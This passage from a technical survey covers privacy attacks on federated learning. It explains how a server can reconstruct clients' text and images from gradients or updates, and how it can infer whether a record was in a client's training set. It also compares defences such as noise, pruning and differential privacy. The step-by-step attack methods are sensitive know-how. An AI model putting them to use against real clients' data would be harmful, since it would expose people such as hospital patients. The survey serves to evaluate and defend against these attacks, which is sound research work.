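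Long texts cause trouble before this limit is reached. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) tested DAGER on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with the model GPT-J-6B. DAGER did very well on single reviews, but its score for matching word sequences was 58 out of 100 for batches of four and 39 for batches of eight. It often merged reviews that began alike, or repeated plausible words. Li and Li's own method scored 89 and 74. It uses separate slices of the gradient, one per attention head, to find candidate sentences, then picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Shrikanth and colleagues go beyond the limit by subtracting the gradients of sentences they have already recovered, which matters most when an observer sees only the sum of many clients' updates.

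The test also needs the error signals of different tokens to be linearly independent. If two tokens have identical signals, the gradient contains only the sum of their vectors, and neither passes on its own. Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues (2025) proved in *GRAIN* that an input lies in the subspace if and only if its error signal is not a linear combination of the others'. They needed this condition for networks that work on graphs, such as molecules, where each layer mixes a node with its neighbours and the signals often depend on each other. Their attack tests small neighbourhoods of atoms and joins those that pass. It rebuilt up to 80% of graphs exactly, including the connections between nodes.

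Noise is a more practical obstacle, because clients may round their gradients to save bandwidth or add noise for privacy, and a yes-or-no test with a tight threshold works poorly in either case. *TIGER* uses the distance to the subspace instead of this test. It starts from arbitrary vectors, moves them gradually towards the subspace, then looks up the nearest words. With added noise, DAGER's recovery fell to almost nothing, while TIGER still found more than 70% of the words at noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001. TIGER also works better on encoder models, where it recovered 60% of the words from batches of 16 sequences.

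Clients can also shrink the gradient by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models. The original weights stay fixed, and the client trains only two thin matrices of a chosen rank $r$. The gradient of the matrix that multiplies the token vectors has only $r$ columns, so it spans at most $r$ dimensions. If the batch has more than $r$ independent tokens, this subspace can't contain them all, and words that are in the batch fail the test. Petrov and colleagues still recovered about 95% of the words at rank 256, but at rank 16 the exact argument covers only 16 tokens per matrix.

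*Breaking the Privacy Promise* reaches the same conclusion for images. With low-rank updates, the gradient no longer determines the input uniquely, so an attacker needs other information to choose among the possible inputs. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) combine the subspace with a search for matching text, and add a penalty that stops the search from drifting in directions the gradient does not constrain. They report strong reconstructions from such reduced updates for both encoder and decoder models, so training fewer parameters makes recovery harder but does not guarantee privacy.

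## Reconstructing data by matching an update

A server that can't solve for a client's data can search for data that produces the same gradient. It knows the loss function and the model it sent out, so it can compute the gradient for any data. It starts from made-up data, compares the resulting gradient with the client's, and adjusts the data until the two agree. This method, called gradient matching, works on convolutional networks and needs none of the special structure behind exact recovery, such as ReLU's zeros or a finite vocabulary. However, the search may end at the wrong data.

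### The search

Take a model that predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, with a single weight $w = 1$. Let the label be $y = 1$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x$. A client with the input 3 sends the gradient 6. The server, which knows the label, first guesses that the input is 2. That guess has a gradient of 2, so the squared gap between the two gradients is 16. The server reduces this gap by gradient descent with a step size of 0.03, which moves its guess to 2.72, then to 3.07, and soon settles at 3. If it had started from −1, it would have settled at −2, which also has a gradient of 6. A server that knows the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which can't be negative, can rule out this second answer.

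Real attacks do this with thousands of unknowns at once. The server looks for dummy data $x'$ and labels $y'$ that solve

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w_t),\; g\big) + \lambda R(x')$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient, $D$ is a distance between gradients, and $R$ is a penalty on implausible data, with a weight $\lambda$. Two distances are common. For a dummy gradient $g'$, they are

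$$D_{\text{sq}} = \lVert g' - g \rVert^2, \qquad D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The cosine distance compares only direction. If $g = (3, 4)$ and $g' = (0.3, 0.4)$, the squared distance is 20.25 and the cosine distance is zero. Ignoring length helps a server that doesn't know the client's learning rate, which only scales the update.

Searching for inputs and labels together is hard. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server usually works out the labels first from the last layer's gradient, then holds them fixed while it adjusts the inputs.

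### Priors, from 2019 to 2026

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced gradient matching, using the squared distance and no penalty. The attack was slow and worked only on small pictures, up to 64 by 64 pixels according to *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022). In 2020, Geiping and colleagues switched to the cosine distance and added a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Natural pictures are mostly smooth and have a lower total variation than random noise, so the penalty steers the search away from noise.

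Later attacks used more information. GradInversion (2021) uses batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance. If the client sends those statistics along with its gradient, the server can require the dummy batch to reproduce them. Other attacks search over the inputs of a pretrained image generator instead of over pixels. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, so the search is much smaller, but the realistic result may differ from the client's actual image. In a systematic comparison of these attacks, *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed photographs of clocks and recovered their outlines but not the times they showed. The generator, trained on ordinary photographs, did badly on guitars in art or cartoon style.

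Text is harder to search for because words are discrete, so the search cannot move gradually from one word to another. LAMP (2022) alternates between adjusting numerical word vectors and rearranging actual words, and uses a language model to favour plausible sentences. *TIGER* moves its dummy vectors towards the gradient's subspace, as the previous section described, instead of comparing full gradients. It uses the subspaces of the first 15 layers together, repeats the search from 500 random starting points and keeps the best result. The server has to know the number of sentences and their lengths, but not the labels.

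On encoder models, where TIGER has to recover all tokens at once, the dummy sentences tend to become copies of one another, because copies lie in the subspace just as the real batch does. TIGER therefore also penalizes dummy vectors that don't span the whole subspace. Removing this penalty lowered the word-overlap score on batches of four sentences from 72 to 41 out of 100. On single 16-token sentences, TIGER with the penalty scored 91, compared with 10 for LAMP.

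For images, Bouros and Liavas added the subspace to gradient matching in November 2026, either as a further penalty or as a strict limit on the search. They measured quality with LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's representations of two pictures, where zero means identical. On a three-layer fully connected network with batches of 16 small colour pictures, their best variant reached a distance of 0.077, against 0.206 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. With batches of 64 the distances were 0.206 and 0.482, and with batches of 256 there was hardly any improvement.

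They also found that the server does better if it overestimates the batch size than if it underestimates it. With 16 real pictures and a guessed batch size of 32, one variant improved from 0.161 to 0.034 because the spare places absorbed duplicates. This figure covers only the 16 best reconstructions, so it applies only if the attacker can recognise the bad ones, which is usually easy with pictures.

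### Several hidden steps

All this assumes that the client sends the gradient of a single step. In FedAvg, the server learns only the total change over $T$ local steps:

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla_w \ell(x_\tau, y_\tau; w_\tau)$$

where $x_\tau, y_\tau$ is the batch at step $\tau$. This is a sum of gradients at $T$ different sets of parameters, and the server knows only the first set, $w_0$. An attack designed for FedSGD divides the difference by $\eta T$ and treats the average as a gradient at $w_0$.

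Suppose the client in the one-weight model has input 3 and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.05. The first gradient is 6 and moves the weight from 1 to 0.7. The prediction is then closer to the label, so the second gradient is only 3.3. The average is 4.65. If the server treats this as a single gradient at $w = 1$, it reconstructs a positive input of 2.71 instead of 3. After three steps it would reconstruct 2.49. In a large model the gradient's direction also changes between steps, so the cosine distance doesn't solve the problem.

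A server that knows a client's settings can simulate its whole training run. In the example, the server tries an input, takes two steps with it, and compares the final weight with the client's. An input of 3 reproduces the client's weight exactly. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an attack on real networks. The server simulates every local step on dummy data, then differentiates through the simulation to find how each pixel should change.

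The client shuffles its images before every pass, so the server doesn't know which image went into which batch. But every pass uses the same set of images, so any summary that ignores order, such as the average image, must be the same each time. The attack gives each pass its own dummy images and penalises differences between their summaries. It then matches the dummy images across passes and averages each matched group.

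Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on small untrained networks, with 50 images per client. When each client made ten passes over its images in batches of five, for 100 steps in total, the attack recovered 49% of handwritten characters and 46% of small colour pictures without knowing the labels. The one-step attack recovered 7% and under 1%, respectively. Not knowing the number of passes or the batch size lowered recovery relatively little. In a test with 50 steps and known labels, the worst wrong guess lowered it from 63% to about 51%.

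Simulation becomes slow as the number of steps grows. A faster approach is to replace the hidden path with a simple one. In 2023, Zhu, Yao and Blaschko searched for one point on the straight line between $w_0$ and $w_T$ where the gradient of the dummy data matches the update. In 2025, Xia and colleagues replaced the line with an adjustable curve. Both methods still use the gradient at a single point, which may not be enough because the total update can point in a direction that no single gradient along the path had, just as a car that drives a kilometre north and then a kilometre east ends up north-east of its start without ever facing that way.

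In October 2026, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, matched the update to an average over the whole curve instead:

$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta T} \;\approx\; \int_0^1 \nabla_w \ell\big(x', y'; w(t)\big)\,dt \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, \nabla_w \ell\big(x', y'; w(t_i)\big)$$

Here $w(t)$ is a curve from $w_0$ to $w_T$, and the attack adjusts its bend along with the dummy data. The points $t_i$ and weights $c_i$ come from seven-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for estimating an integral from a few well-chosen points.

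Ghosh and Bhattacharya gave themselves the client's real images and every hidden state to test the reasoning separately from the search. Even at the best single state on the true path, the gradient had a cosine distance of 0.024 from the average gradient after 100 steps, and 0.045 after 250. Using two points on a fitted curve reduced these distances to 0.008 and 0.014.

The next table gives the quality of reconstructions from small convolutional networks, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared pixel error.

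| Where the attack reads the gradient | Colour pictures, 100 steps | Colour pictures, 250 steps | Characters, 100 steps | Characters, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point only (2020) | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| One point on a line (2023) | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| One point on a curve (2025) | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Seven points on a curve (2026) | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

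Averaging over the path helps most when the path is long. The attack works about as well with three points as with twelve. All the methods perform worse when a client's data cover only a few categories, which is common in federated learning.

### How realistic is the threat?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk, and Du and colleagues called the attacks constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. But Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that many real deployments are vulnerable. Almost every setting differs between their experiments.

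| Study | Model | Client's data | Local steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues | Small networks, mostly untrained | 50 images of 28×28 or 32×32 pixels | 10 to 500 | Up to 55% of images recovered with unknown labels |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | ResNet-18, a deep network, pretrained on photographs | 1 to 512 chest X-rays or eye scans | 1 to 128 | Clear leak only for the client with one image |
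| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18 and other standard deep networks | Batches of 4 or 8 small images in the tests of local steps | 1 to 10 | Failure after a few steps |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | Small networks | Images of 28×28 or 32×32 pixels | 100 and 250 | 23 to 27 dB |

The number of local steps only partly explains how well reconstruction works. In Du and colleagues' tests, reconstructions from small batches became unrecognisable, by their threshold, after three to six mini-batches, even when the server knew the client's settings. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered only 5% of colour pictures after one pass of ten steps, but 47% after five passes totalling 50 steps. Repeated passes reuse each image, which gives the search more information about it. Further steps protect the client when they bring in new images. Repetition helps the server only up to a point, though, and recovery fell to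 7% with 500 steps on single images.

The amount of data therefore matters more. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch has exactly the same gradient. The network that Dimitrov and colleagues used for colour pictures has about 2.1 million parameters, and each picture has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem applies above about 685 pictures. The same threshold applies to a FedAvg update, which has no more numbers than a gradient. Du and colleagues say a typical client has thousands to tens of thousands of examples, far more than any client in these experiments had. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety, since the other batch may look like noise, and a server with a good prior would reject it.

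Larger images also make the search harder. With ResNet-18 and a single step, Du and colleagues got good results only below 64 by 64 pixels and with fewer than 30 images. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel count, so doubling the width and height of every image would double the bound. But their proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, while the real objective has many minima. An upper bound also can't show that attacks must fail.

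These limits apply only to the search, and an observer may have other methods. SPEAR recovered whole batches exactly, which contradicts a later claim by Du and colleagues that an honest-but-curious server solving equations could recover only a single image, and only from a shallow model.

Experiments seem to disagree on whether training makes a model safer. Du and colleagues followed nine networks through 100 rounds and found that attacks worked only early on. For VGG-11, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Dimitrov and colleagues saw recovery fall from 66% in the first round to 38% in the eleventh. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a trained model produces similar gradients for different examples, which makes it harder to tell which example a gradient came from.

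Hatamizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, got sharper pictures in later rounds. This was because their model began with pretrained parameters and their attack uses the batch-normalisation statistics, which kept the attack's quality fairly constant throughout training. For clients with more than one image, the sharper pictures looked like real chest X-rays but matched no patient in the training set, so they weren't evidence of a leak.

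Researchers disagree about what to assume the server knows. Du and colleagues rank assumptions by how easily a server could meet them. The model, the gradient, and the size and number of the images come first, followed by general priors. They consider knowledge of the client's learning rate and batch size a strong assumption, and batch-normalisation statistics an even stronger one, because clients needn't send either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues assume that an honest-but-curious server has both, since it holds the configuration files and receives the clients' statistics. Their assumption is safer for a system in which the server sets the training configuration, and the attacks that guess these settings suggest that hiding them wouldn't help much.

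Studies also use different thresholds for success. Du and colleagues treat an LPIPS distance above 0.1 as completely unrecognisable. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's best colour reconstructions after 100 steps have a distance of 0.149, so they would count as unrecognisable, although their signal-to-noise ratio of 26.5 dB is far above the 19 dB at which Dimitrov and colleagues count a colour picture as recovered. LPIPS depends on which network computes it, so the comparison is rough, but the same picture could easily count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

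These results indicate that current searches threaten a client with a few dozen small images in the early rounds of training a simple network. Nobody has shown that they work on a hospital that trains a deep network on thousands of large scans. The risk to the smallest clients matters more than the risk to the average one, because a server can pick them out: it needs to know how many examples each client has in order to weight its update. The server can also keep their updates from the first rounds and search for as long as it likes. Dimitrov and colleagues' experiments took up to 36 hours on one graphics card. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' simulated federation, the attack exposed only the client with a single X-ray, out of nine clients.

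The evidence is less reassuring for text. Du and colleagues saw little threat to language models, partly because attacks had focused on text classification rather than generation. But TIGER's tests on decoder models use next-word prediction, the usual way to train generative models. These tests cover only single gradients, and the token limit also applies to TIGER.

### Defences without a guarantee

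Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. They may prune an update by setting some of its entries to zero, or quantise it by rounding every entry to a few allowed values. They can also add a little random noise. All three methods degrade the update that the observer tries to match, but they also make the trained model somewhat less accurate.

Du and colleagues tested four such defences in a system of 100 clients against three attacks, including ROG, which was designed for degraded gradients. ROG searches for a low-resolution version of the picture, which leaves fewer unknowns. Rounding each entry to two bits (four possible values) stopped the attacks with an accuracy loss of at most 5% in one of the tests. Clipping, which limits the size of an update, had almost no effect on the attacks even when it reduced accuracy. Du and colleagues concluded that most defences work with little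 loss of accuracy, but they counted losses of up to 30% as acceptable.

How good a defence looks depends on the attack used to test it. Dimitrov and colleagues tested noise and pruning as defences on the handwritten-character task, comparing their full attack with a simpler simulation that uses the same dummy images in every pass. Both attacks were given the labels.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Images recovered, simpler attack | Images recovered, full attack |
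|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 68.9% | 25.0% | 48.0% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.03 | 66.1% | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Pruning 20% of entries | 68.8% | 40.5% | 51.5% |
| Pruning 50% of entries | 66.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The full attack still recovered one image in six under the stronger noise, though someone who tested that noise with only the simpler attack would conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

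The same thing happened with text. When clients stored their gradients as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, DAGER's yes-or-no test recovered nothing, while TIGER's score dropped only from 99 to 95. TIGER's resistance to noise depends heavily on the size of the batch, however. These are its word-overlap scores for 16-token texts on Gemma 3, a Google language model with four billion parameters:

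| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The model's accuracy on a question-answering task barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. A client could therefore add much more noise than these tests did and lose little accuracy, but it isn't known how much text TIGER could then recover.

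Other proposals change what the server receives. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their attack fails if clients keep their batch-normalisation statistics to themselves, or if the server doesn't have the current model. But Dimitrov and colleagues attacked networks that don't use batch normalisation, so keeping the statistics private protects only against attacks that depend on them. Hiding part of the model or update is also risky, because a small part may be enough to reconstruct the data. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using the gradient of one early block with 2.27% of its parameters. The reconstruction was better than with the full gradient (an LPIPS distance of 0.088 instead of 0.205), since the smaller gradient was easier to match.

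Guo and colleagues advise clients to use larger batches and more local steps, and say that users who follow their full advice needn't worry about current attacks. Such advice can become outdated. Reconstructions from 250-step updates improved from 12 to 23 dB in six years, and updates that are safe from today's attacks have no protection if the server stores them and tries again later. A limit that holds for every attack, including future ones, requires the calibrated noise of differential privacy.

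## Inferring membership and other facts without reconstructing data

An observer who already has a copy of a record may only want to know whether a particular client trained on it. This is much easier than reconstruction. To rebuild a batch of small colour pictures, a server has to find 3,072 unknown numbers for each one. A server that already has a picture can compute its loss and gradient, and needs only a yes or a no. The answer can still do harm. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) give the example that anyone who learns a hospital trained on a patient's record also learns that the patient went there.

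Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe membership inference as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record in the training data, trains a model, and gives the observer the model and the record. The observer guesses whether the record was included. Repeating the game many times gives a true-positive rate for every false-positive rate, and Ye and colleagues define leakage as this whole curve. The result depends on what the referee changes between repetitions. Most of the experiments below keep the trained model fixed and draw records at random, so their results average over people who are easy to detect and people who are hard to detect.

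### What gives a member away

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a member of the training set usually has a lower loss than a similar record outside it. The simplest membership test labels every record whose loss is below a threshold as a member. This test works poorly on its own because some records, such as a typical picture of an apple, may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

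A server that receives individual updates can also test whether a client trained on a record by measuring the angle between the record's gradient and the client's update. Zhao and colleagues explain that, in large image classifiers, the gradients of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Suppose all gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, and a client's update is the sum of $n$ of them. The cosine between the update and any gradient in the sum is $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the cosine with an outside record's gradient is zero. With 1,000 examples, a member's cosine is only 0.032, but two random directions in a space of a million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so 0.032 stands out. Real gradients are not exactly perpendicular, since two pictures of apples, for example, produce gradients that point in similar directions.

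Both signals are stronger when the observer follows them over many rounds. At several points in training, Zari and colleagues recorded the probability that a client's model gave to a record's correct label, and they trained a small neural network to recognise the pattern typical of members. In the experiments in *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened considerably after about 60 rounds.

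### Comparing one client with the others

The server still has to decide how large a cosine, or how small a loss, is suspicious for this particular record. Statisticians would use a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(M)}{p_{\text{out}}(M)}$$

Here $M$ is the measured signal, $p_{\text{in}}$ is how likely that value is if the client trained on the record, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is how likely it is otherwise. The server can't estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ because it has no updates that it knows include the record. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only $p_{\text{out}}$, estimated from the other clients' updates. If clients hold different data, nearly all of those updates come from training without the record.

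In each round $t$, the server measures the signal for every client. It fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the other clients' values, and computes how much of this distribution lies below the target client's value $M_t$. It then averages over all $T$ rounds:

$$\tilde\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

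where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the other clients' cosines average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the target's is 0.010, then the target is two standard deviations above the mean and scores 0.977 for that round. (When the signal is the loss, a low value is the suspicious one, so the comparison runs the other way.)

Averaging scores over many rounds makes members easier to distinguish from non-members. A non-member's scores fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5. If the 300 rounds were independent, this average would have a standard deviation of only 0.017. A member whose cosine is typically just half a standard deviation above the others' would average 0.64, far above the usual non-member average, even though no single round would be convincing. The gain is smaller in practice because the client reuses the same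 data, so the rounds are not independent.

Zhu and colleagues also discard any other client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case it holds the record too. With their usual ten clients, this rule can't discard any client, because no value in a set of nine can be more than 2.83 standard deviations from the set's mean.

The table gives the percentage of members each method found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with ten clients and 300 rounds. AlexNet and ResNet-18 are image classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories, and DermNet contains photographs of skin diseases.

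| Signal | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Angle | 7.3 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss over many rounds | 25.3 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Angle averaged over many rounds | 54.7 | 44.0 | 19.9 |
| FedMIA with loss | 53.8 | 57.4 | 35.6 |
| FedMIA with angle | 67.0 | 68.7 | 31.8 |

Following the signal over time helped the attack most, and comparing clients usually helped further. Some changes that make reconstruction harder had little effect on this attack or strengthened it. It found more members when clients trained for more local epochs (passes over their data), and it remained effective as clients' datasets grew. It also improved with more clients, because the server could better estimate how non-members look. It was much weaker against generative image models, where it found at most 4.5% of members.

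When each client's data covered only a few categories, FedMIA found 98 to 99% of members. Zhu and colleagues note that this case is partly trivial, because a record's label alone may show which client it belongs to.

### The same attack from different positions

FedMIA works only for a server that sees individual updates. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured how much the observer's position matters by running the same type of attack from the server and from a participant. Four participants trained a model together, each sending its parameters after every epoch. The server saw all four sets of parameters, while the attacking participant saw only their average.

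In both positions, the attacker used a neural network. For each candidate record, the network received the record's loss, gradient and layer outputs from the model at five different epochs. The attacker trained the network on many records already known to be members or non-members (15,000 and 5,000 for CIFAR-100). The test used equal numbers of other members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

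Nasr and colleagues also let both attackers interfere with training. An attacker can change the parameters it sends to raise the loss on a chosen record. If a participant holds that record, its training sharply lowers the loss again, and if nobody holds it, the loss stays high. The server can also isolate a participant by sending back only that participant's parameters instead of the average.

The table gives the accuracy of each attack in percent. Texas100 contains hospital discharge records and Purchase100 contains shopping histories.

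| Data and model | Server, watching | Server, raising the loss | Server, isolating | Server, doing both | Participant, watching | Participant, raising the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Texas100 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Purchase100 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 82.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

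In every row, a server that only watched did at least as well as a participant that interfered, so seeing individual updates helped at least as much as being able to break the protocol.

The participant's disadvantage grows with the size of the group. With AlexNet, a participant's accuracy was 89.0% in a group of two, 78.1% with three members, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five, although the main comparison gives 73.1% for four. In a group of two, the participant can subtract its own contribution from the average and obtain the other's parameters exactly. With hundreds of clients, a participant would presumably learn much less. The figures for participants may also be somewhat too high, because the participants' CIFAR-100 data overlapped, and a picture that several of them hold affects the average more.

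Repeated updates on the same data mattered for both attackers. Each pass over the data pushes the gradients of the training examples closer to zero, so the difference from outside records accumulates. The timing also matters. Nasr and colleagues explain that a model first learns features common to all the data, which reveal little about any one record, and later starts to learn the outliers. Zari and colleagues repeated this experiment using only the probability of the correct label. These are the server's accuracies with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, in percent:

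| Epochs observed | Nasr and colleagues | Zari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 57.4 | 64.0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 79.5 | 86.4 |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 85.1 | 89.5 |

The simpler attack did better here and needed about 1 MB of memory instead of 1 GB. It did worse on the shopping data, with 60.1% against 72.4%.

Part of this success comes from overfitting, where a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. By the end of training, Zari and colleagues' AlexNet classified 99% of the training pictures correctly but only 36% of new ones, and they point out that an operator might have stopped much earlier. But overfitting doesn't explain everything. Nasr and colleagues attacked two finished CIFAR-100 models, trained without federated learning, that had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. Their attack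 was 74.3% accurate against DenseNet, which has 25.6 million parameters, but only 64.3% accurate against a ResNet with 1.7 million. They suggest that a model with more capacity also memorises more about its training data.

Assuming that the attacker knows 15,000 members, half of a participant's data, is strong but may matter less than it seems. Against finished models, Nasr and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no known members, and it was at most about three percentage points less accurate. A more serious limitation is that they report mainly average accuracy, not the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

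### Language models

Attacks based on the angle between gradients work badly on language models. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, studied clients that fine-tune a pretrained language model together. Different texts produce very similar internal vectors, with cosines between 0.91 and 1 in one test, so the texts' gradients are far from perpendicular. Fine-tuning also takes only a few passes over the data, so the observer gets fewer repeated measurements.

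Their attack, ProjRes, adapts DAGER's span test to whole texts. The server runs the candidate text through the model up to a layer that the client is training. It then splits the resulting vector into a part in the subspace of the client's gradient and a remainder, and adds up the absolute values of the remainder's entries. In the earlier example, where the subspace was the plane in which the third coordinate is the sum of the first two, the member $(1, 0, 1)$ has a remainder of 0 and the non-member $(1, 1, 0)$ has a remainder of 2. The server needs one gradient from one client, and doesn't need known members or earlier rounds.

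Deng and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Clients used batches of 16 texts, and the datasets range from short sentences (CoLA) to long film reviews (IMDB).

| Model | Hidden dimension | CoLA | SST | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
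| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

None of the seven earlier attacks they tried, including FedMIA, exceeded 0.75. Long texts are harder for ProjRes, as they are for DAGER.

These results apply to single-step gradients, not to FedAvg updates. The clients also trained unusually large modules, and smaller ones should leak less. The LoRA matrices for Qwen2.5 had a rank of 2,560, while Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER with ranks of 16 and 256. Each experiment used 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure false-positive rates below 1%.

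Deng and colleagues also write that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy, but their measurements show otherwise. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 and batches of 16, its AUC on CoLA was still 0.86. With ten times as much noise, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. But that much noise also ruined the model, reducing its accuracy on a task with two possible answers from 91% to 51%.

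### Soybeans and a colluding client

For nearly all of these attacks, the same researchers designed both the attack and its test. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an independent test and invited the public to attack models trained on genetic data. The aim was to measure how well differential privacy protects clients from an untrusted central server (NIST, 2025).

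Genetic data are hard to protect because they have many columns and few rows. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) describes hospital systems with 50 or 100 patients who have a certain condition, and millions of columns of raw data for each. Reconstruction is also hard to define for such data, since most of a person's genetic code matches a public reference and guessing that part reveals nothing. But about 30 well-chosen genes were enough to identify more than 80% of the individuals in the data.

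In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) describes the soybean task, in which he competed. Four clients trained models to predict which of four seed coat colours a plant would have, using 125,767 gene variants per plant. Each client's model had three versions: one without differential privacy ($\varepsilon = \infty$), one with $\varepsilon = 200$ and one with $\varepsilon = 10$.

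The attacker acted as the server but could only send inputs to each client's model and read its predictions. For each client, it had a pool of 23 to 95 records that might have been in the training data and another of 20 to 83 records that certainly were not. One client colluded, so the attacker knew exactly which records that client had used. De Carvalho Bertoli calls this server malicious, but it never departs from the protocol, so it is an honest-but-curious server colluding with one client.

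The attacker combined seven standard membership classifiers with the loss, and used the colluding client's records to learn how to weight each. For each of 73 new records, he had to name the client that had trained on it or say that none had. Random guesses would be right about 26% of the time.

| | $\varepsilon = \infty$ | $\varepsilon = 200$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 53.4% (39 of 73) | 38.4% (28 of 73) | 24.7% (18 of 73) |
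| Best other attack | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |

With so few records, only the lead in the first column is statistically significant.

De Carvalho Bertoli also measured true-positive rates for the colluding client, which had 13 members and 103 non-members among its records. He compared the combined attack with a simplified likelihood test that uses only the loss. With one false positive allowed, the loss test found 12 of the 13 members in the unprotected model but none at $\varepsilon = 200$. The combined attack found six in the unprotected model and four at $\varepsilon = 200$, so testing with the loss alone would again have made the defence look better than it was. Neither attack found any members at $\varepsilon = 10$, but 13 members are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

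The guarantee is very weak at these settings. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, $\varepsilon = 10$ doesn't rule out an attack that finds every member at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A better attack might succeed where these two failed.

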